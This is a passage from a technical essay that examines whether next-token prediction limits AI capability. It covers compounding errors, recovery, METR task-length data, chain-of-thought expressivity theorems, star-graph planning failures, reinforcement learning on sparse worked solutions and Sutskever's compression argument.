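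This helps only if k grows more slowly than n. Suppose that key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and others never do. If k is the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens and a 37% chance of being correct. If key tokens are always 9% of the text, the same text has 900 of them and a 0.01% chance, and that chance again falls exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, but their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend heavily on distant context, which is a fixed share. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so they have described how LeCun's conclusion could fail but haven't shown that it does.

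### Adding recovery

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on course and off course. At each step, a system that is on course goes off with probability e, and one that is off course returns with probability r. Let x be the long-run share of time off course. This share is stable when departures balance returns, so (1 − x)e = xr, which gives

x = e / (e + r)

If e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the system's chance of being on course levels off at about 95%. LeCun's formula gives a 0.004% chance of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens because it counts only answers in which the system never slipped. Both numbers are right, but they apply to different needs. We mostly care whether a mathematical proof is on course at the end, while we may care whether a surgical robot ever slips.

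Recovery must also be fast enough. With e still at 0.01 but r at only 0.001, the system would spend 91% of its time off course. One way to raise r is to add a checker, such as Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If the checker rejects a step, the model can try another. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison may be between autoregressive models with and without a checker. Miranda proposes this experiment but reports no results, so the post gives a reason to test LeCun's premise but doesn't refute it.

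A system can also compensate for errors by generating several answers and choosing the most common one. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 17.9 percentage points. Such a gain is possible even if errors compound uniformly, though Arbuzov and colleagues say otherwise. If each answer has a 37% chance of being right and the wrong answers rarely agree with each other, the right answer will usually win the vote. LeCun's formula could therefore be true of each answer but misleading about the system as a whole.

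### When a model sees its own mistakes

Errors might also make further errors more likely, which would be worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps.

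All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

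To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made every previous answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that long contexts cause some of the decline. This decline was smaller in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When they inserted wrong answers into the record, accuracy fell further, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

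Reasoning models behaved differently. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may have benefited from starting their reasoning afresh each turn, since the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

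Reasoning also allowed models to do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add with at least 80% accuracy:

| Reasoning model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
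| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never corrected them, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that when e is this small, LeCun's formula implies that a slight gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length that a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

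This is an artificial task, and a model could add the numbers in groups instead of one after another, so the results don't tell us how many dependent steps it can take. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents. Still, the reasoning models in the experiment write one token at a time, like the others. LeCun expected further training only to reduce e, but here the reasoning models' earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely, without the redesign he thought necessary.

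### A theorem about long stretches of text

Cao and Vempala ask what next-token training guarantees about longer stretches of text. They imagine a tester, a program that is given the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. It might check whether the brackets match. If it flags 3% of the model's continuations and 1% of the real ones, its advantage is the difference, 0.02.

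Their theorem, from December 2025, fixes a limit on the tester's size and running time, a window of k tokens, and a small tolerated advantage ε. Under these conditions, a procedure based only on minimising next-token loss will, with probability at least 0.9, produce a network whose output no such tester can distinguish from the training text with an advantage above ε. The network must be larger for a longer window, a larger tester or a smaller ε, but not for a longer document.

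The proof works roughly like this:

1. Suppose some tester catches the model with advantage α. A modified model could then make the continuations that the tester flags less likely.
2. Cao and Vempala prove that this modification lowers the average next-token loss by at least α²/(4k). For an advantage of 0.1 and a window of 100 tokens, that is 0.000025 per token.
3. A slightly larger network has room for the modification. If training the larger network doesn't lower the loss by that much, no tester of the permitted size could have caught the smaller one.
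4. The loss can't fall below zero, so it can't keep dropping by this amount as the network grows. The procedure therefore reaches a network that passes, usually after trying only two sizes.

Minimising the loss removes any flaw that a small enough tester could detect, including flaws that span many tokens, and nobody needs to know what the tester checks for. This is a good answer to the claim that a model trained on one token at a time can only learn patterns one token long.

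The theorem is a weaker answer to LeCun. The tester always starts from real text, so the theorem doesn't cover a model continuing its own mistakes, which is where Sinha and colleagues found problems. Small flaws can also add up. If each stretch of k tokens independently had a 1% chance of containing a detectable flaw, 63% of texts with 100 stretches would contain at least one. Cao and Vempala say their result addresses accumulated error, but it does so only within this kind of test.

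The theorem is also limited to recurrent networks, an older design that carries a working memory from token to token, and doesn't cover transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss available to a network of a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The bound on the network's running time grows exponentially with k, which is why the theorem doesn't contradict the paper's example of a number too hard to factor. Passing the test means resembling the training text, so a model trained on text full of false claims could pass by making false claims at the same rate.

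### Do longer tasks show a constant rate of failure?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has collected the most widely discussed data on how success declines with task length. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human completion time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's original suite contained 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning.

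Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. If an agent has an even chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two. The theory also predicts the time horizon at other success rates:

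80% horizon / 50% horizon = log(0.8) / log(0.5) = 0.322

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for a 50% success rate and 15 minutes for an 80% success rate, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and that agents at the time weren't very good at recovering from failures.

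A constant failure rate fits a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, much less well. On the original suite, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

That comparison depends partly on METR's method. METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately, but reads it off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives the curve as

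success at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. The ratio of the two horizons is therefore always 4^(−1/β). A ratio of 0.322 requires β to be about 1.22, while Claude Opus 4.5's figures imply about 0.58. If an agent did unexpectedly well on a few very long tasks, the curve would flatten, and its 80% horizon could fall even though it had done no worse on short tasks.

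Ord has since withdrawn the assumption of a constant failure rate, for a different reason, and now says that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls over time. Zhao reports that Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a value of 0.6, an agent that completes half of the tasks of one length would complete 35% of tasks twice as long, instead of the 25% expected at a constant failure rate.

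A declining failure rate would count against LeCun's argument, but the data may not show one. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on hard tasks and 1,000 minutes on easy ones. Its average success rate will fall quickly at first, as it fails the hard tasks, and then slowly, because nearly all of its remaining successes are on easy ones. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant for each kind of task.

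Zhao proves that METR's curves can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and suggests comparing repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task of a given length, two independent attempts will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. How often the attempts agree therefore shows how much the tasks differ.

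In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the evidence pointed toward a rising rate. But on METR's newer suite, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Its conclusions also depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that a long task is like a short task that continues for longer.

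That assumption is doubtful. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post based on experience at METR, explains that METR avoids long tasks that people could easily split into short ones. The post suggests that long tasks may also require more judgment, more specialised knowledge, or better time management. An agent might fail an eight-hour task because it chose a bad strategy in the first minute, which would reveal little about errors per token. People also do worse on longer tasks. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. Ord says this slower decline might be because people correct their mistakes better, or because the data mix people of different abilities.

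Time horizons have since grown much longer. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR used its newer task suite to estimate a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March cut recent models' values by up to 20%. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In May, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

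Even a rough figure of 16 hours is hard to reconcile with a high rate of permanent errors. If such a task required an agent to write 10 million tokens, and the agent succeeded half the time, a constant e would have to be about one in 14 million. Agents surely make ordinary mistakes far more often than that, so they must either repair most of them or make most of them where they don't matter.

### What survives

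LeCun's formula still applies to errors that a system can't undo. Suppose an agent recovers from every ordinary error, but one token in a million leads to an irreversible one, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Its chance of avoiding irreversible errors is 99% over 10,000 tokens, 37% over a million, and 0.005% over 10 million. Recovering from ordinary errors postpones the exponential decline but doesn't prevent it, so very long tasks require either an extremely low rate of irreversible errors or safeguards such as backups.

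The formula is also a reasonable warning about mistakes that a system can't detect. A model that has never learned a historical date, and can't look it up, won't notice that it has written the wrong one. Voting among several answers won't help if they all reflect the same gap in its knowledge. The longer an unchecked report is, the more likely it is to contain a false statement. But this is also true of reports by people and text from diffusion models, so it is no reason to single out autoregressive models.

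LeCun's proposed planner would help most with irreversible mistakes, because it compares predicted results before acting. However, a language model can also write out several options and compare them before it acts, so the need for foresight doesn't show that a separate planner is necessary. Errors can build up in LeCun's design too, because its world model predicts a series of future states, each based on the one before. Roboticists usually handle this by carrying out the first part of a plan, observing what happened, and planning again, which is a form of recovery.

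## What step-by-step generation can compute and what its training can teach

Even a model that never made a mistake might do too little computation to solve some problems. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, whether it is completing "Los Ange" or answering a hard mathematics question, so critics object that it can't do more computation for harder problems. Computer scientists have proved versions of this objection for models that must answer immediately, but a model that can write down intermediate steps largely avoids this limit.

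### Answering at once

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups two at a time. A model reads the list of swaps and must immediately name the cup with the ball. A person would follow the ball from swap to swap. A transformer with 61 layers has only 61 rounds of processing, however long the list is, so it can't follow the ball through a long list that way.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the limits of such a model using a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of simple gates can solve it with the same number of layers for inputs of every length. Each gate computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The layers may get wider as the input grows, but not exponentially wider. Earlier work, much of it by Merrill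 and Sabharwal, had proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its parameters.

TC⁰ includes addition, multiplication and sorting, so such a model could still do a lot. But TC⁰ probably doesn't include the cup problem. Following the ball means simulating a finite-state machine, a device always in one of a fixed number of states that changes state with each new input. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ circuits can't simulate every such machine, although nobody has proved it. TC⁰ probably also excludes the problem of working out whether a driver can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets.

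These results describe what happens as the input grows without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. A big model might track the ball through 20 swaps at once and lose track of it after 2,000.

### Writing the steps down

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. To find the parity of 10110, a model can write the parity so far after each bit:

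| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A 1 flips the previous entry and a 0 leaves it alone. The last entry is the answer. A longer string requires more tokens, but no single step gets harder. The same method works for the cups if the model writes the ball's position after every swap.

The model still does a fixed amount of computation per token, but it can do more in total by writing more tokens. Because each new token enters the network at the first layer, a 61-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 61,000 layers in sequence. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, and a choice among 250,624 tokens carries at most 18 bits, so the model may need many steps.

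Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much these steps help, depending on how their number grows with the length of the input, n:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which this helps |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cups |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

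Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for which problems a computer can feasibly solve.

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer generates one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol it wrote, its new state and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent token that recorded a symbol there.

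The construction assumes an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified network, and numbers that need more digits as the text gets longer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues that doesn't need this growing precision. They showed that chain of thought lets a transformer with finite precision and a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

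A definition of AGI might require a system to be able to use more computation on harder problems before it answers. In principle, a language model that writes out its steps meets this requirement as well as any computer program does. But this method takes a lot of computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

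### How simple can the predictor be?

Much of this power comes from the loop that feeds each token back in, not from the transformer. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which only calculate a weighted sum of the input for each possible token and pick the token with the highest score. A linear predictor that answers at once can't compute even the parity of two bits, but with only about log n intermediate tokens it can compute the parity of n bits. Each intermediate token helps because picking it is a yes-or-no decision, which a weighted sum alone can't make.

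Malach proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor would learn to approximate it. He also trained a simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply two four-digit numbers. It learned from texts that spelled out every step of long multiplication, and got 96.9% of new problems exactly right. GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in an earlier study, but it was a general-purpose model without this special training, so the comparison is uneven. Still, the worked steps let a simple network do well. A linear model trained on simple stories did less well. It had 162 million parameters, but GPT-4 graded its writing slightly below that of a transformer with about 1 million.

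Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) point out in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that Malach's construction uses a different predictor for each step, whereas a real language model uses the same network every time. They prove that one predictor is enough and that it can be a single artificial neuron. The neuron calculates a weighted sum of the tokens so far and outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Each token's weight depends only on how far back the token is.

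To imitate a circuit, the neuron produces each gate's output at a particular step. If it produces the outputs of three gates at steps 1, 2 and 3, the connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third both span one step. They would then have to use the same weight, even if the circuit gives them different ones. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 avoid this problem for four gates, because the gaps between pairs of steps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no repeats. Mathematicians call such a set a Sidon set, and one exists for any number of gates. With s gates, the last step is on the order of s².

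The "single neuron" can be very large, since imitating a circuit of 1,000 gates could take on the order of a million weights and a million steps. The result still implies that repeating one very simple operation can carry out any polynomial-time computation.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found that a language model's computing power doesn't come from training. They used a system of 1,857 rules that can run any computer program. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols of a string, appends one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. A language model that applies every rule correctly can also run any program by repeating these steps.

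Meta's Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules after an automated search found a suitable prompt. Lewandowski and colleagues then tested networks with random parameters. They left these networks untrained and trained only an encoder, which translates the system's symbols into inputs for the network, and a decoder, which translates its outputs back. Above a certain size, several kinds of random network also applied every rule. The encoder and decoder contributed to this result, since they had to arrange the symbols so that the random network would give the right outputs. Both demonstrations also need a loop that moves the model along a string of unlimited length, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

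Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves "programmability", or how easily someone can get a model to do a particular computation. They also argue that language models' failures at planning or reasoning don't come from an inherent limit on what the models can compute. They are right, but the ability to run any program is little evidence of intelligence. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, can also run any program, and nobody thinks the grid can reason. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, including a generally intelligent one if such a program exists, but someone would have to write it first.

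### Computing something is different from learning it

Malach similarly concludes that if some computer program could achieve AGI, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn to do so from suitable data. In his proof, however, suitable data means texts that record the intermediate steps of the computation the model should learn. Training an AGI this way would therefore require records of an AGI at work, and he acknowledges that long records of this kind may be costly or impossible to obtain.

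Unlike the universal approximation theorem, Malach's result comes with a practical way to find the right parameters once the data exist, so the remaining problem is getting the data.

Magen and colleagues show that the training data determines whether their neuron can be learned efficiently, even though the functions it can compute stay the same. If the training texts show every intermediate token, linear programming, a standard method, can efficiently find suitable weights. If the texts show only questions and final answers, no efficient algorithm can learn every such neuron, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them.

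In their experiment, they trained a conventional image-recognition network on 45,000 pictures, and it classified 72.15% of new ones correctly. They then recorded all the network's intermediate values on 4,000 pictures and trained a single neuron to predict those values in sequence. The neuron was 72.11% accurate and agreed with the original network on over 99% of the test pictures. But the original network had already learned how to recognise the objects, and the neuron only learned to copy its calculations.

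The number of steps also affects how hard a task is to learn. Malach found that a predictor that can combine more bits at once needs fewer intermediate tokens to compute a parity, but learning each step becomes exponentially harder for common training methods. Training a model to go straight from question to answer may therefore fail even though the model could, in principle, compute the answer.

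### Copying the easy steps and missing the hard one

Next-token training can also fail on an easy problem, even when every training example is correct. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan demonstrate this with graphs shaped like stars. Several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to find the one that ends at a given goal. For example:

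- The connections, in scrambled order, are 9→4, 7→8, 2→6, 7→3, 8→2 and 3→9.
- The start is 7 and the goal is 6.
- The correct answer is 7, 8, 2, 6.

The difficult choice is at 7, which leads to both 8 and 3. A simple way to choose is to work backward from 6, since only 2 leads to 6, only 8 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 8.

During training, however, the model is given the correct answer up to the token it must predict, a method called teacher forcing. To predict 2, it already has "7, 8", so it only has to find the connection that starts with 8. Predicting 6 is just as easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later tokens no longer helps it learn to plan. It would have to learn the whole backward search from its errors on the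 first choice alone, which it fails to do.

The trained model therefore picks a path at random and follows it perfectly, often to the wrong place. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) summarises Bachmann and Nagarajan's accuracy results. They tested a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. None did better than chance, even with only two paths of length five, where a guess is right half the time. Mamba's failure suggests that attention isn't the cause.

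This problem differs from LeCun's accumulating errors because his formula assumes a small error rate at each token, while here the error rate at the decisive token is as high as it could be. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no software wrapped around the model could recover a plan from it. That seems too strong for this task, since with two paths a program could check whether the answer ends at the goal and, if it doesn't, make the model try again. But ten such choices in a row would give 1,024 combinations, and with more choices, trying them all would soon become impractical.

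Their remedy, which they call teacherless training, replaces the correct answer in the model's input with placeholders, so the model has to predict the whole path from the question. The shortcut no longer works because there is no "8" to look up. This solved the problem in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* notes that it didn't work consistently.

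A chain of thought is another way to avoid the problem. If the training texts first wrote the path backward, as 6, 2, 8, 7, every token would require only one lookup, and the model could then copy the path in the right order. The problem in the experiment arises when texts present a plan's result without the work that produced it, as many texts do. A detective story mentions muddy boots in the first chapter because the author has already decided who the murderer is, but the text doesn't show the author making that decision.

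The results don't prove that next-token training always has this effect. A model that found the correct first step would have a lower loss, so the training objective favours the right solution, but the training process fails to find it. Cao and Vempala's theorem about long stretches of text doesn't rule out this failure, because it assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. The models were also small, and researchers have found signs that some larger ones choose a later word before writing the words that lead up to it.

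### Tasks with many good answers

Creative work usually has many possible results, unlike a star graph, which has one correct path. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed simple tasks that imitate two kinds of creativity. Some require the model to find new connections in a network of facts, as people do when they invent a pun or an analogy. Others require it to construct new patterns, as people do when they design a mathematics problem or a protein. The researchers judged whether the answers were original and varied as well as valid.

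These tasks require the model to choose an idea before it starts writing. Someone making up a pun on "bank" has to think of both meanings first, even if the word comes last. A model trained on finished puns is given the set-up when it predicts the punch line, so it may learn to complete puns without learning to create them. Nagarajan and colleagues found that next-token training produced short-sighted models that memorised too many of their training examples. Teacherless training and diffusion models produced more diverse and original answers.

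Nagarajan and colleagues also tested seed-conditioning, which varies a model's answers by adding random noise to its input. The usual method, temperature sampling, adds randomness each time the model picks a token. Seed-conditioning worked about as well, and better in some conditions. This may be because the noise can determine the whole idea before the first word, whereas a random choice at each token risks mixing several ideas.

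The tasks are minimal by design, so we can tell why a method fails on them, but not how much that failure matters for writing a novel or choosing a research project. The results are also better evidence against the training method than against generating text from left to right. With seed-conditioning, the model can still write one token at a time.

### A sentence that is easier to write than to finish

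Cao and Vempala's example about prime factors shows a different kind of limit, which better training probably couldn't remove. A program that chooses the primes first can easily write "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 × 97", but a left-to-right model has to write 8,633 first and then find its factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

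Cao and Vempala make this precise by assuming that any efficient algorithm finds the factors at most 1% of the time once the numbers are large enough. Cryptographers commonly make assumptions of this kind. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A program that can choose the primes first can generate these texts efficiently, with exactly the right probabilities.
2. Suppose that an efficient left-to-right model could also do this accurately.
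3. Someone could then give the model the words "The prime factors of N are", where N is the product of two large random primes, and read off the factors.
4. The model would therefore be an efficient method of factoring, which contradicts the assumption.

The star graph and the factoring sentence both put a result before the information that would make it easy to find. In the star graph, the right next token is easy to compute, and the model fails only because training doesn't teach it how. More data wouldn't help with the factoring sentence, because its next token is hard to compute.

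People have the same limitation. A teacher writing a factoring exercise chooses the factors first, as Cao and Vempala's program does. Neither the teacher nor the language model could factor an unfamiliar 600-digit number. A large enough quantum computer could in theory factor such numbers efficiently, but nobody suggests that human intelligence depends on this ability.

The model in the proof outputs only the sentence, while the teacher can work out the answer privately before writing it. A model that can write a hidden chain of thought first could also do this, by choosing two primes there and multiplying them before writing the sentence from left to right. Neither the model nor the teacher could still factor a number that someone else supplied. The example therefore doesn't show a gap between people and language models that can make notes.

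### When worked solutions are rare

Most texts don't show every step, which matters if next-token training works best on those that do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when only a minority of texts show every step. Each example was a string of 50 bits followed by its parity. A quarter of the examples gave the parity so far after every bit, as in the table above, and the rest gave only the final answer.

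They trained transformers to predict the next token on more than 10 million of these examples. When the models always chose the most likely token, they still did no better than chance. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50.

The models could have represented the parity function without writing any steps, since even a shallow transformer can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. Learning to do so from final answers was hard because changing any one of the 50 bits reverses the answer, so a nearly correct method does no better than guessing. The long solutions were much easier to learn from because each step depends on only two earlier tokens.

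During pretraining, the models in fact learned to write correct long solutions, but they rarely used them. Consider what a model sees in 1,000 training examples:

- 250 have long solutions. These always begin with the first bit of the string, since that is the parity after one bit.
- 750 have short answers. About 375 of these happen to match the first bit too.

Once the first bit is written, the text therefore ends there in 375 of 625 cases, or 60%. A model that always takes the most likely option stops at that point, and its answer is only a guess. Stopping is the more likely option whenever fewer than a third of the examples have long solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this threshold for a simplified linear model and saw about the same threshold in transformers.

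When the models instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, they wrote a long solution a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time. The long solutions and half of the guesses were right, for an accuracy of 62.5%. If the guesses are independent, a majority vote among 101 such answers would be right more than 99% of the time. The pretrained models had therefore already learned what they needed to solve the problem.

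Reinforcement learning changes how often the model uses the method. In the simplest version, called STaR, the model answers many questions and then trains on the answers that were correct. The software keeps all 250 long solutions but only 375 of the 750 guesses. Long solutions now make up 40% of the data, which is above the threshold, so the model starts to write them even when it always picks the most likely token.

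Each round doubles the odds of a long solution, because it removes half the guesses. If only 1% of the original examples had long solutions, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 64:99 in six rounds, enough to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this approach works for the simplified model unless long solutions become exponentially rarer as the strings get longer.

They saw similar results on harder tasks. GPT-2 models trained to multiply five-digit numbers, mostly from examples that gave only the final answer, got almost nothing right when they chose the most likely token at each step. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to nearly 100%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with reasoning in only 5% of the examples. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched and then passed the accuracy of a model trained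 on full reasoning. By the end, its solutions differed from those in the examples, and the researchers suggest that it was drawing on its earlier training on ordinary text.

However, reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and it sometimes failed when the researchers started it too early in pretraining. In their hardest test, the models had to multiply seven-digit numbers, and only 10% of the examples showed the working. Even after 38 hours on a graphics processor, the models never learned to write correct long solutions, so there were almost no successes to reward. Random guessing couldn't help either, because a guess at a 14-digit product is right about once in 100 trillion attempts.

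### What follows for "pure" predictors

The theorems count against the claim that no next-token predictor could perform the computation general intelligence requires. If an efficient program for general intelligence exists, a transformer that writes intermediate steps could in principle run it. The claim could still hold only for a model that has to answer immediately. Most people also need intermediate steps for some problems, such as multiplying two seven-digit numbers.

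It is more plausible that predicting human text won't teach a model everything it needs. People usually publish a proof without the failed attempts, or a story without the planning. The star graph shows that a model can learn to reproduce such a text almost perfectly and still miss the one decision that mattered. This is a real reason to doubt that a model trained only on finished texts would become generally intelligent. But it would be much less of a problem if the texts included more of the working, which would require no change to the model's architecture.

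Reinforcement learning can supply some of that working, because the model produces its own attempts and learns from the successful ones. This requires a way to recognise success, which is easy to find for multiplication but hard for a novel or a business strategy. The experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues also start with data that contain some correct solutions, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning can discover a method that appears nowhere in the training text.

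Methods like STaR make it harder to define a "pure" next-token predictor by its training. In STaR, the model still learns by predicting the next token, and the only difference is that the texts are its own correct answers. Anyone who defines AGI to exclude models trained only to predict the next token would have to decide whether the exclusion covers models trained this way.

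## The argument that predicting text well requires understanding

Many researchers expect next-token training to produce real understanding because they think a model couldn't predict human text well enough without it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made the best-known case for this in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), they recorded it the day after GPT-4 launched.

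Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the culprit's name. To predict the next word well, a reader has to work out who did it. Sutskever said that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He thought better prediction was perhaps the most important difference between GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT. The same month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it.

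The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Processes in the world produce text. A weather report depends on the weather, and a love letter depends on what its writer feels.
2. The best prediction of a text depends on the processes that produced it.
3. Training pushes a model toward the best prediction.
4. Training therefore pushes the model toward representing those processes.

This kind of representation is a world model, so Sutskever and LeCun could agree that general intelligence needs one. LeCun's 2022 design includes a world model as a separate module, whereas Sutskever expects a network to develop one because having one lowers its loss.

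### Prediction as compression

Sutskever came to this view by thinking about compression, which means storing data in fewer bits. He told Huang that if you compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely texts and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives a text the probability p, the ideal length of its code is

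code length in bits = −log₂ p

A text with a probability of 1/16 needs 4 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 needs about 10.

A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 as the first token, "cat" 1/4 after "the", and "sleeps" 1/2 after "the cat". The encoder then works as follows:

1. It divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "The" gets 0 to 0.5.
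2. It divides that range among the possible second tokens. "Cat" gets the first quarter, 0 to 0.125.
3. It divides again, and "sleeps" gets the second half, 0.0625 to 0.125.
4. In binary, the numbers in this range are exactly those that begin 0.0001, so the encoder sends 0001.

Someone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the sentence from these four bits. A worse model that gave "cat" a probability of 1/16 would need six bits. Since the code length is the sum of the losses on each token, training a model to lower its loss also trains it to compress.

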